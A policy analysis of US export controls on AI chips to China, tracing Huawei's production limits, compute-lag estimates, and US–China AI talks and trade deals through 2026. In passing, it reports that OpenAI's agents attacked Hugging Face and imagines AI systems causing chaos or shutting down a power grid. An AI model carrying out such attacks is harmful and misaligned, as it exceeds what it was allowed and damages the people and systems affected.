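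Even if China's memory industry grew faster than that, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be far more than it makes now, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic and thinks China's memory is one generation behind the best, while Epoch AI says it is two generations behind.

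By about 2028, memory should matter less and the power of each chip should matter more. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so Epoch AI expects SMIC's circuits to remain about half as dense as TSMC's through 2030. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of such a machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

Huawei could make up for this with bigger chips, but bigger chips are more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI calculates that a process in which 70% of phone chips worked would produce large AI processors of which only 12% worked. This is probably why Huawei made the processors in its 2026 chip smaller. McGuire notes that the new chip has less raw processing power than its predecessor.

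Huawei stacks one layer of circuits on another to get around the lithography problem. The controls have left this route fairly open. China can still buy most of the machines that bond the layers, and the Dutch company Besi, which makes some of them, got 45% of its sales from China in late 2025, up from 27% in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI.

Critics also argue that scarcity has made Chinese companies more efficient. Chan describes models that use only part of their network for each word, and others that store numbers less precisely to save memory. Anthropic answers that companies need compute to discover such methods, because they have to run many experiments. Chinese companies also publish much of this work, so their American competitors can use it on far more chips.

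Chinese companies say they are short of compute. DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper, according to McGuire. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge", and who didn't think imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Executives who want chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but DeepSeek's experience supports its claim. When it tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, it could not complete the training and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

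The controls on chips have probably strengthened China's effort to build its own industry, while the controls on chipmaking machines and memory have reduced what that effort can achieve. The second effect looks larger until about 2030. After that, which effect is larger depends on chip stacking and Chinese lithography, neither of which has yet worked at scale for AI chips.

### A fair comparison

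McCormack and Pascoe recommend comparing the results of sanctions with what would have happened without them. For the chip controls, that means estimating how many chips China would have bought. Nvidia got 20 to 25% of its revenue from China before the controls, according to McGuire, so suppose that China would have ended up with 20% of the world's AI compute.

McGuire writes that the compute used to train leading models doubles about every six months. If compute were all that mattered, a country whose share of the world's compute halved would therefore fall six months further behind. The table uses this to convert compute into months for three cases. The last case excludes smuggled and rented chips, using Epoch AI figures which imply that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

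| Case | China's compute (H100 equivalents) | Share of the world's 20 million | Lag if only compute mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4 million | 20% | 14 months |
| Controls as they have worked | 2.8 million | 14% | 17 months |
| Controls without smuggling or renting | 1.2 million | 6% | 24 months |

By this estimate, the controls have added about three months to the American lead and would have added another seven if nobody had smuggled or rented chips.

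But the actual lag is four to seven months, not the 17 the calculation gives. Smuggled and rented chips can't explain the difference, because the 2.8 million already includes them. It must come from something else, such as distillation, more efficient methods, published research, or American companies using much of their compute to serve customers. If the calculation's other figures shrink in the same proportion, the controls have added only about one month, and stopping all smuggling and renting would add two or three.

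This is too little to produce the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible, unless the United States also stops distillation or compute begins to matter more. Anthropic expects compute to matter more because AI systems are starting to do AI research, and a company with more chips can run more of these systems.

The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Without the controls, Huawei could have had its chips made at TSMC, so China might have had more than 20% of the world's compute. But its share might also have been lower, because Chinese companies have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four biggest American spenders planned about $650 billion for 2026, according to Chan. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips. If so, the controls explain part of the spending gap too. The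 restrictions of 2024 and 2025 may not yet have had their full effect, because Chinese companies trained many of their current models on chips they already had.

### When Beijing expects to catch up

The terms China will accept depend on how soon it expects to catch up, and its plans give only indirect evidence of that. The 2014 plan aimed at leadership by 2030. According to Chan, the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls, which shows urgency but not how long China expects the breakthrough to take.

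Huawei has published plans to release its first AI chip with stacked circuits in 2030, and it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to Epoch AI. TSMC aims to introduce such a process in 2029, so even if everything goes to plan, Huawei expects to be about two years behind TSMC on density in 2031. Companies rarely publish pessimistic roadmaps, so Huawei may privately expect a longer gap.

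Beijing may not think it needs to match the United States. Chan says that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching AGI than about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, which requires enough chips rather than the best ones. The research firm Bernstein projects that Chinese production capacity will exceed Chinese demand by 2028, according to Forkast. If Beijing measures itself this way, it would expect to wait about two years. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 15 years was for the most advanced chips.

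Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests that it wants American chips now and independence from them later. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China between people who want to buy H200s because companies lack compute and people who want to rely on Chinese chips. Beijing considered making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order. McGuire thinks Beijing blocked the weaker H20 to bargain for something better, but Beijing still held back after the United States offered the H200.

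Some of these disagreements should become easier to settle by the end of 2027. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until February 2027 to obtain licences. If the rule works and compute matters as much as Anthropic thinks, Chinese models trained after that should fall further behind on tests their developers haven't seen. Researchers would also have to track distillation, because a crackdown on it could widen the gap by itself.

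Huawei's output in 2027 will show how much Chinese industry has progressed. If it falls to around 1% of Nvidia's, Huawei's earlier output depended on foreign memory. If it stays near 4%, engineers can take the new chips apart to see whether the memory came from CXMT or from smugglers. If Beijing starts buying H200s in large numbers, its leaders probably expect to need foreign chips for longer than their plans imply.

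## What happened to US–China talks on AI as the controls tightened

China's expectations about catching up are hard to observe, but its behaviour after each new restriction is public. If tighter controls made Beijing unwilling to deal with Washington on AI, the clearest sign would be cancelled talks, because China has cancelled talks over other disputes. In August 2022 it broke off climate and military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island. It does not seem to have cancelled a meeting on AI because of the chip controls. But the AI meetings have so far produced only shared principles and ways to communicate, and neither country has agreed to limit its AI development.

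### Talks under Biden

China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England, on 1 November 2023, two weeks after the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China. China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Wu told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI, which sounds like a complaint about the controls.

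Two weeks later President Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, and they agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of AI. According to the Chinese account, Xi objected to the controls at the same meeting, telling Biden that holding back Chinese technology was a way of containing the country and denying its people their right to development.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the White House official who later testified for Anthropic, led the American side with a colleague from the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side. China said afterwards that its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions in AI. The United States said its delegation had raised China's misuse of the technology. Neither government announced an agreement or a date for another meeting, and they held no second round before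 Biden left office.

The Geneva talks are the best early evidence that the controls got in the way, but they are weak evidence. The two governments distrusted each other and were discussing a new subject, so they might have achieved just as little without the controls. They also cooperated at the United Nations that year, where each supported the other's resolution on AI, the American one in March and the Chinese one in July.

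On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixteen days later the Bureau issued its controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines. China retaliated the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it did not go back on the nuclear statement. It kept its trade retaliation separate from an AI agreement that required very little of it.

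### A long gap, then three summits

After the December 2024 rule, the two governments held no dedicated talks on AI for more than 21 months. This period best fits the argument that controls make China less willing to settle, and the talks resumed only after the United States loosened the controls. The rule allowing case-by-case approval of H200 sales took effect in January 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and the next AI talks, a follow-up to that meeting, took place in September.

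But other things also changed in those 21 months. Trump replaced Biden, and the two countries fought a tariff war for much of 2025 before agreeing to a truce that autumn. Trump was unlikely to arrange talks on AI risk while he was raising tariffs on Chinese goods every few weeks, regardless of the export controls. The H200 decision and the AI talks may both have resulted from the truce.

The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Trump also avoided confronting Xi over the AI race, in Beijing in May and again in Washington in September, because he did not want to upset improving relations.

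### What each side wanted in September

By late summer both governments had a new reason to talk, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report that the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published before the September talks, describes the two governments' opening positions.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, wanted to discuss keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. According to a Reuters report that the Center quotes, the United States also wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, and suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves". These proposals would not have limited what either country could build.

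Many observers took a post by the state broadcaster, CCTV, as a signal of Beijing's conditions for talks. In it, CCTV asked the United States to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also said that if the Americans wanted to talk about rules, they should first show that the rules bound their own companies, for example through independent audits.

Chinese officials could use the first condition to argue that the chip controls are a matter of competition rather than safety, and demand that Washington concede this before going further. Or the condition could let the two sides discuss dangerous AI without settling their argument about chips. So far China has mostly taken the second approach, complaining about the controls while continuing to attend the talks.

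The Center thinks the United States has already met much of the second condition. The Trump administration has in effect been licensing the most advanced American models and has delayed some releases, while exempting Chinese open-weight models. A law in Illinois will require independent audits of advanced AI from 2028. This makes the condition look less like a pretext for refusing, but Beijing could raise it again because the administration has kept its licensing framework secret.

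The Center also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This would require more of China than anything it has agreed to so far, particularly if the tests led to limits on the open models Chinese companies publish. But the proposal is only a phrase, and the two sides may understand such phrases differently. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes, for example, that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many different senses.

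### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the talks, Bessent rejected the idea of pausing AI development. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center.

He may be right, but there is no public sign that any American government has asked. Four days later, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, which Beijing dismissed. But his plan kept the chip controls in force, so Beijing's reaction is poor evidence of how China would respond to a pause on more equal terms.

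Beijing says it is not trying to build a general superintelligence, and it describes the lightly regulated American companies as the danger to everyone else. If that were entirely true, China would lose little from a pause at the frontier and should be happy to propose one. Chinese companies are working hard on general models, so the claim is probably at least partly propaganda. But Beijing would find it awkward to defend if the United States made a serious offer.

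If China did refuse, it might be because a pause would keep it behind the United States, and the controls are part of the reason it is behind. Bessent spoke of the refusal as a fixed fact about China that American policy has to work around.

### A dialogue and a channel

On 20 September Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The talks were about trade, but China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they also discussed AI. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

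On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva meeting of 2024 had also been a first dialogue on AI, and in November journalists were expecting the first one to take place in Shenzhen, so each attempt seems to have started over.

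Who leads the talks matters more than how they are numbered. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting. The Commerce Ministry named He Lifeng and Scott Bessent as the two leads for AI, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. They have the authority to make deals, which the officials in Geneva lacked. But because they also handle tariffs and minerals, either of them can more easily hold up talks on AI safety over a trade dispute.

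Xi then visited Washington. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China said in its account of his talks with Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, and that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for AI is "super intelligence") would meet by November.

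### The November rule

The Commerce Department released the remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The rule took effect on the day they met.

Bessent was behind both the rule and the talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had pushed for tighter controls for months and got them a few hours before leaving for Asia with Trump. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent was signalling that cooperation on AI risks would not come at the expense of the chip controls.

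The rule had taken that long partly because Trump was courting Xi and some of his advisers were wary of a commercial fight with China. Supporters of tighter controls got their chance in November, when the Republicans lost the midterm elections and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, resigned over an affair with a businesswoman whom the United States suspects of spying for China. Asked that week about the divisions among his advisers, Trump said that one view was "you don't want to insult China", and that neither view was wrong or right.

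China responded on 17 November through two ministries. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. It also said it hoped the two countries would return to "resolving differences through consultation and cooperation", in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

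Both ministries said that the rule went against understandings the two presidents had reached. Accusing Washington of breaking a deal is a narrower complaint than accusing it of containment, and implies that Washington could repair the breach. American officials say that the controls are not up for negotiation, but Remler expected the Chinese side to bring them up in Shenzhen.

### What the two sides agreed in Shenzhen

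Xi met Trump at the airport on 18 November, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). At their meeting the next day, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

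Trump's remarks were harder to reconcile. At the APEC summit he said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated. Perhaps he objects only to rules made by many countries. Xi has been promoting a wider body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the two presidents may also want different forums.

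Bessent gave the most specific account. He told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. If China shares that understanding, the agreement goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would have to decide, for example, whether a drone strike on a single ship is a major military action, and whether an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute counts as human involvement.

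Before the September talks, Xi said in a speech that AI must always be "under human control", so the Shenzhen agreement gave China a version of something it had asked for in public. The agreement is therefore easy to explain without American pressure.

Bessent and He had also planned to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and the emergency channel in Shenzhen. The achievements Bessent listed in the CNBC interview did not include progress on any of these. Bessent said American AI companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

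If Bessent is planning on many years and his Chinese counterparts on two or three, then, like the two sides in the worked model, they would both gain from a deal but cannot agree on its terms. The agreement on military AI avoided this problem because both countries can promise that a human will approve an attack without knowing how far behind China is.

### Beijing waits

China had not taken the threatened countermeasures by early December. On 24 November, three days before its suspension of the 2024 ban on mineral exports was due to expire, it extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* observes that Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. At about the same time, an airline owned by China Southern agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

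This was a mild response to a rule that could do a lot of damage. The Institute for Progress had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from renting data centres abroad. China had answered the December 2024 controls within a day.

Chinese scholars explained the restraint as patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that different American agencies had "different practices" and that China was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, but that it "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". Brian Wong of Hong Kong University called the approach "calibrated patience". All three said or implied that China could still retaliate.

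Zhou's remark suggests that Beijing blames Trump's officials for the rule more than it blames Trump, and hopes he will overrule them. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, made the same point to China Money Network, calling Trump "Xi's best option". Beijing soon had some encouragement when Nvidia brought Huang back as chief executive after Trump lobbied for it, which Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called "a huge victory" for the Chinese. But Trump had said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would not mind if it got none.

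If this reading is right, China expects the controls to loosen and is waiting, so it has little reason to retaliate against them or make concessions because of them.

On 30 November China announced that exporters of advanced humanoid robots would need licences from 29 December. The Commerce Ministry cited national security, but *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, treats the move as a response to American restrictions on foreign robots in July. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article for German investors, cites a Reuters report that restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products will follow. Those could be the delayed response to the chip rule, but it is too early to tell.

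Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with trade, AI regulation and Taiwan on the agenda. Much of the trade truce, including China's suspension of its controls on rare earths, runs out less than four weeks later.

### How much the controls explain

The table sets each meeting beside the last major change to the chip controls.

| Meeting | Last major change to the controls | Result on AI |
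|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Tightened 2 weeks earlier | Declaration on the dangers of advanced AI |
| Woodside, November 2023 | Tightened 4 weeks earlier | Plan for government talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tightened 7 months earlier | No agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Tightened 13 months earlier | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Loosened 4 months earlier | Plan for talks |
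| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Loosened 8 months earlier | Incident channel and further dialogue |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened 3 days earlier | Human involvement in major military decisions, and a promise of guardrails |

The meetings held soon after a tightening went no worse than the others, which is fairly good evidence that controls don't stop China from talking. It is much weaker evidence about whether they stop China from agreeing to limits on its AI, because no outcome in the right-hand column caps how much compute China may use or how good its models may be.

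The absence of limits doesn't show that China refused them, either. The American agenda in September did not include any, Bessent had ruled out a pause in advance, and Trump campaigns against regulation. It's not clear that anyone on the American side would have wanted to discuss a cap on training, even if a Chinese official had come to New York ready to do so.

The timing of controls may also make them look more harmless than they are. If Washington holds back new controls while relations are delicate, as it did for months in 2026, the ones it does issue will tend to come when China is least likely to walk out of talks. The summits may also have continued for reasons unrelated to AI. Both presidents want to keep the trade truce, and they either enjoy each other's company or find it useful to appear to. Xi also wants calm relations before the Communist Party's congress in 2027. A leader with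 a worse relationship with Trump, or with less to lose from a new tariff war, might have responded to the November rule by cancelling the Shenzhen meeting.

China has its own reasons to discuss AI safety. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system causing chaos across China would threaten the party's hold on power, and that Beijing probably thinks such a system is most likely to come from an American company that is rushing. A government with that fear would want an incident channel under almost any chip policy, especially after the Hugging Face attack.

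The controls have not yet given the United States the long lead that the debate is about, which is the most important limitation of this evidence. The meetings show how Beijing reacts when the United States announces restrictions, and it may react differently if its best models fall two years behind.

### Signs of hardening or softening

Chinese officials have complained about the controls since at least 2023, so another angry statement from the Commerce Ministry would be very weak evidence that China had become less willing to bargain over AI. Retaliation limited to trade would not be much stronger evidence, since China retaliated that way in 2024 and later agreed to talk about AI again.

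Beijing would be hardening its position if it cited the chip rules as its reason for cancelling the AI dialogue or refusing to schedule it, demanded relief from the controls before discussing safety at all, or stopped using the incident channel. Refusing to repeat the statement on nuclear weapons would be a particularly bad sign, because China gave up almost nothing by making it.

The restrictions on AI products that Reuters expects would be harder to interpret. If Beijing required licences for exporting chips or AI services, it would probably be copying the Americans. Restricting the publication of China's most capable open models would hurt foreign companies that rely on them, but many American safety researchers want such a restriction.

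Beijing would be softening if it made a significant concession while the controls were still in force. The most likely one is the joint testing it has already mentioned, provided that American experts could see the results and that a dangerous result had consequences. Sending engineers to the dialogue along with trade officials would be a smaller step.

Even then, if China agreed to joint testing a week after an AI system had shut down a power grid, fear of AI would be a better explanation than the American lead. If Chinese models fell clearly further behind after the remote-access rule took full effect in 2027, and Beijing accepted joint testing without a disaster prompting it, that would support Anthropic's view that a lead brings better terms. If Beijing instead withdrew the proposal as its models fell behind, that would support the critics.

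## Whether lifting the controls can be traded for an agreement

So far Beijing has talked about AI without insisting that Washington lift the chip controls first. Agreeing to limit its own AI would be a much bigger concession than talking. To win that concession with the controls, the United States would have to offer to lift some of them, and China would have to believe the offer.

Offering to lift the controls is difficult because they serve two conflicting purposes. They give Washington leverage only if it is willing to lift them, but preserving the American lead requires keeping them. Suppose the controls keep the United States a year ahead, and Washington offers to lift them in return for inspections and a cap on training. If China accepts, the lead starts to shrink, and Washington loses some of the leverage it would need to enforce the deal. If Washington can't accept that, it can't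 make the offer. American officials have also sent conflicting signals. Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" implies that the controls are not negotiable, but the changes to the H20 and H200 rules imply that Washington will loosen them for fairly little in return.

The problem is smaller if the government treats controls on chips differently from controls on chipmaking machines. An H200 adds a fixed amount to China's compute and will be out of date in a few years, while a chipmaking machine keeps producing chips for much longer. The United States could therefore bargain with chips and keep the controls on machines. It has already used chips and licences in several bargains, though never to get anything on AI safety.

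### What each side has paid

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, and China began restricting exports of seven rare earth elements. In July the administration promised to let H20 sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as part of a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets.

The exchange that autumn was more explicit. At the end of September the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by companies on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, three weeks later. Bessent then said, in an interview quoted by the research firm Kharon, that the United States would suspend its rule for a year "in return for the suspension" of the Chinese controls.

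The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the rest of the terms. China was to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, end its investigations of American chip companies, buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year and stop shipments of chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspended measures against Chinese shipping. The terms also cover sorghum and softwood logs, but not AI safety.

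The central exchange undid two measures that were less than six weeks old when the leaders met. The United States did not lift the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, so the deal is poor evidence of what China would concede to have them lifted. It is better evidence that China can win relief by retaliating. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. If Beijing can get American rules suspended by restricting minerals, it has less reason to offer limits on AI.

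The two governments also described the deal differently. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the American concessions after the meeting, but according to China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting*, it did not explicitly confirm that it would end its investigations of American companies. The White House claimed that China's new licences amounted to "the de facto removal" of its mineral controls since 2023. A year later, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still had its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports for American military use.

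The H200 decision of December 2025 was the largest relaxation of the chip controls, and China made no public promise in return. The United States imposed a 25% charge that went to the Treasury. To collect it, the government required the chips to pass through the United States, according to International Business Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*. Beijing discouraged purchases and had not approved imports by June 2026. On 17 November, five days after Huang resigned, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, about 2% of its revenue, compared with 20 to 25% before the controls.

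In September 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng extended the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. Bessent said they had discussed whether they "could do a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent also complained that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until the same date. China kept its own measures on hold, including the minerals ban it imposed after the chip controls of December 2024. That ban is now suspended until 27 January.

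| Date | What the United States gave | What China gave | AI safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Promise of licences for the H20 | Rare-earth magnets | None |
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year, lower tariffs | New rare-earth controls and minerals ban suspended for a year, soybean purchases | None |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Nothing in public | None |
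| November 2026 | Suspensions extended by two months | Suspensions extended by two months | None |

The AI dialogue took place alongside the trade talks, but neither government seems to have made easing the chip controls depend on it. So nobody knows whether China would accept limits on its AI in return for chips.

### Selling relief dearly, or selling chips freely

Salib and others who want a mutual deal on AI would keep the controls in place and lift them only in exchange for major concessions. This works only if China badly wants the controls lifted, and the remote-access rule should help. When Chinese companies could rent the best American chips in Malaysia, Beijing had little reason to make concessions for the right to buy them. If the rule closes that route, being able to buy the chips will matter more to China.

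Some supporters of the controls think no offer of chips would win China's cooperation. The Hindustan Times editorial *Jensen Huang's Offense Wasn't Infidelity* considers whether Trump could get Xi's help against the misuse of Chinese open-weight models by sending him all the chips he wants. It concludes that "there's no evidence China wants to cooperate", so the United States should stay ahead. But the evidence is missing partly because Washington has never made such an offer. China has also proposed joint testing without being offered any chips, which suggests at least some interest in cooperating.

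Huang and some officials in the Trump administration prefer to sell China chips that are good but not the best. Huang has warned for years that cutting off Chinese customers only helps Huawei. If Chinese companies kept building their systems around American chips, China would have more to lose from a break with the United States, and Washington could threaten to cut off the supply in a future dispute.

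Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that China takes American chips and still builds its own. Beijing has told data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools domestically. It has reportedly told AI companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips, while it considers allowing H200s for advanced research. In Bresnick's account, Beijing uses American chips to fill the gap until it can do without them. Because China knows that Washington could cut it off at any time, a temporary relaxation doesn't change its plans.

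American companies have behaved similarly when they doubted a supplier. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief, why firms may not reverse* cites research finding that the 2018 and 2019 tariffs made affected American companies much more likely to drop their Chinese suppliers. They needed three years on average to find a new one elsewhere in Asia. A company that has made that search has little reason to go back when a government suspends a tariff for two months. A Chinese company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips is in a similar position.

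Bresnick concludes that strict controls would now do little to strengthen China's drive for self-sufficiency. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told CNBC that Huang's departure could push Beijing harder toward it. Either way, selling chips won't make China dependent for long if its government is determined to avoid dependence. The threat to cut off supplies also weakens with use, and Washington already used it on the H20 in 2025.

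Bresnick thinks chip shortages are the most significant threat to China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. If he is right, China should value American chips highly now, but less each year as its own factories improve. An offer to relax the controls may therefore lose much of its value to China if the United States waits for a longer lead before negotiating.

### Chips as a poor bargaining chip

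Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) treats both policies as mistaken because they assume that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It argues that smugglers get around the controls, that companies such as DeepSeek get more out of the chips they have, and that a country benefits from AI mainly by using it, which does not always require the largest models. It would prefer that the United States and its partners combine limits on the compute available for training, rules about who can use a finished model and for what, and identity checks on cloud customers.

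The argument about leaks is a good reason to expect only a small concession from China, which won't give up much for chips it can smuggle or rent. But that argument was stronger in April, before the remote-access rule. The argument about efficiency is weaker, because Chinese companies that make good use of scarce chips still say they want more. The offer to lift the controls also only has to be valuable to China during the negotiations and long enough afterwards to keep the deal in place.

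Chatham House's other complaint, that American policy has been "inconsistent and mercurial", matters more for a settlement. Chatham House is mainly worried about allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which have to plan around American rules, but China faces the same uncertainty when Washington offers it relief.

### Whose promise it would be

The Affiliates Rule shows how little a suspension commits the United States to. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring note in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that the Bureau has not repealed the rule and can bring it back without further notice. China has kept the same option for its export controls on minerals. Suspensions can be enough for a trade truce, because each side can retaliate quickly if the other breaks it. They suit an agreement on AI much less, because China might dismantle a project or reveal how many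 chips it has, and it could not undo either step.

China also has to guess which Americans will make the decisions. According to the Hindustan Times editorial, Trump's security advisers had pushed to close loopholes in the controls and Lutnick had rebuffed them. Within days of Huang's resignation, the advisers got their way. Then Trump helped Huang return. Anyone in Beijing who relied on Lutnick's view in October would have misjudged US policy in November, though his view might prevail again by January.

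Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to NDTV. That may reassure Xi for now, but Trump has about two years left in office and shares power with Congress.

Congress is close to limiting what the president can offer. In July, lawmakers added three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last senator whose approval the bills needed approved them on 3 December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or a similar check on exported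 chips. The MATCH Act would direct the administration to negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines and then impose American controls on those allies' companies.

The defence bill has passed every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything attached to it because he wants the military spending. The bills could still change, since Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill last year. But the stage when administrations usually lobby for such changes is largely over.

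If the AI Overwatch Act became law this month, its ban would last until at least June 2028. The act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, which could make it harder for later administrations to loosen them, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer in The Standard. China would then have more reason to expect the controls to last, as people who rely on a long lead want, but less reason to believe a president who offered to lift them.

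The midterm elections are another reason Beijing could reasonably expect any relief from Trump to be temporary. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in a syndicated article on NDTV, said the Democrats were signalling strongly that they would press for strict controls on advanced AI chips once the new Congress takes office in January. That gives Beijing a reason to take chips quickly if it wants them, but not to make a lasting commitment in return.

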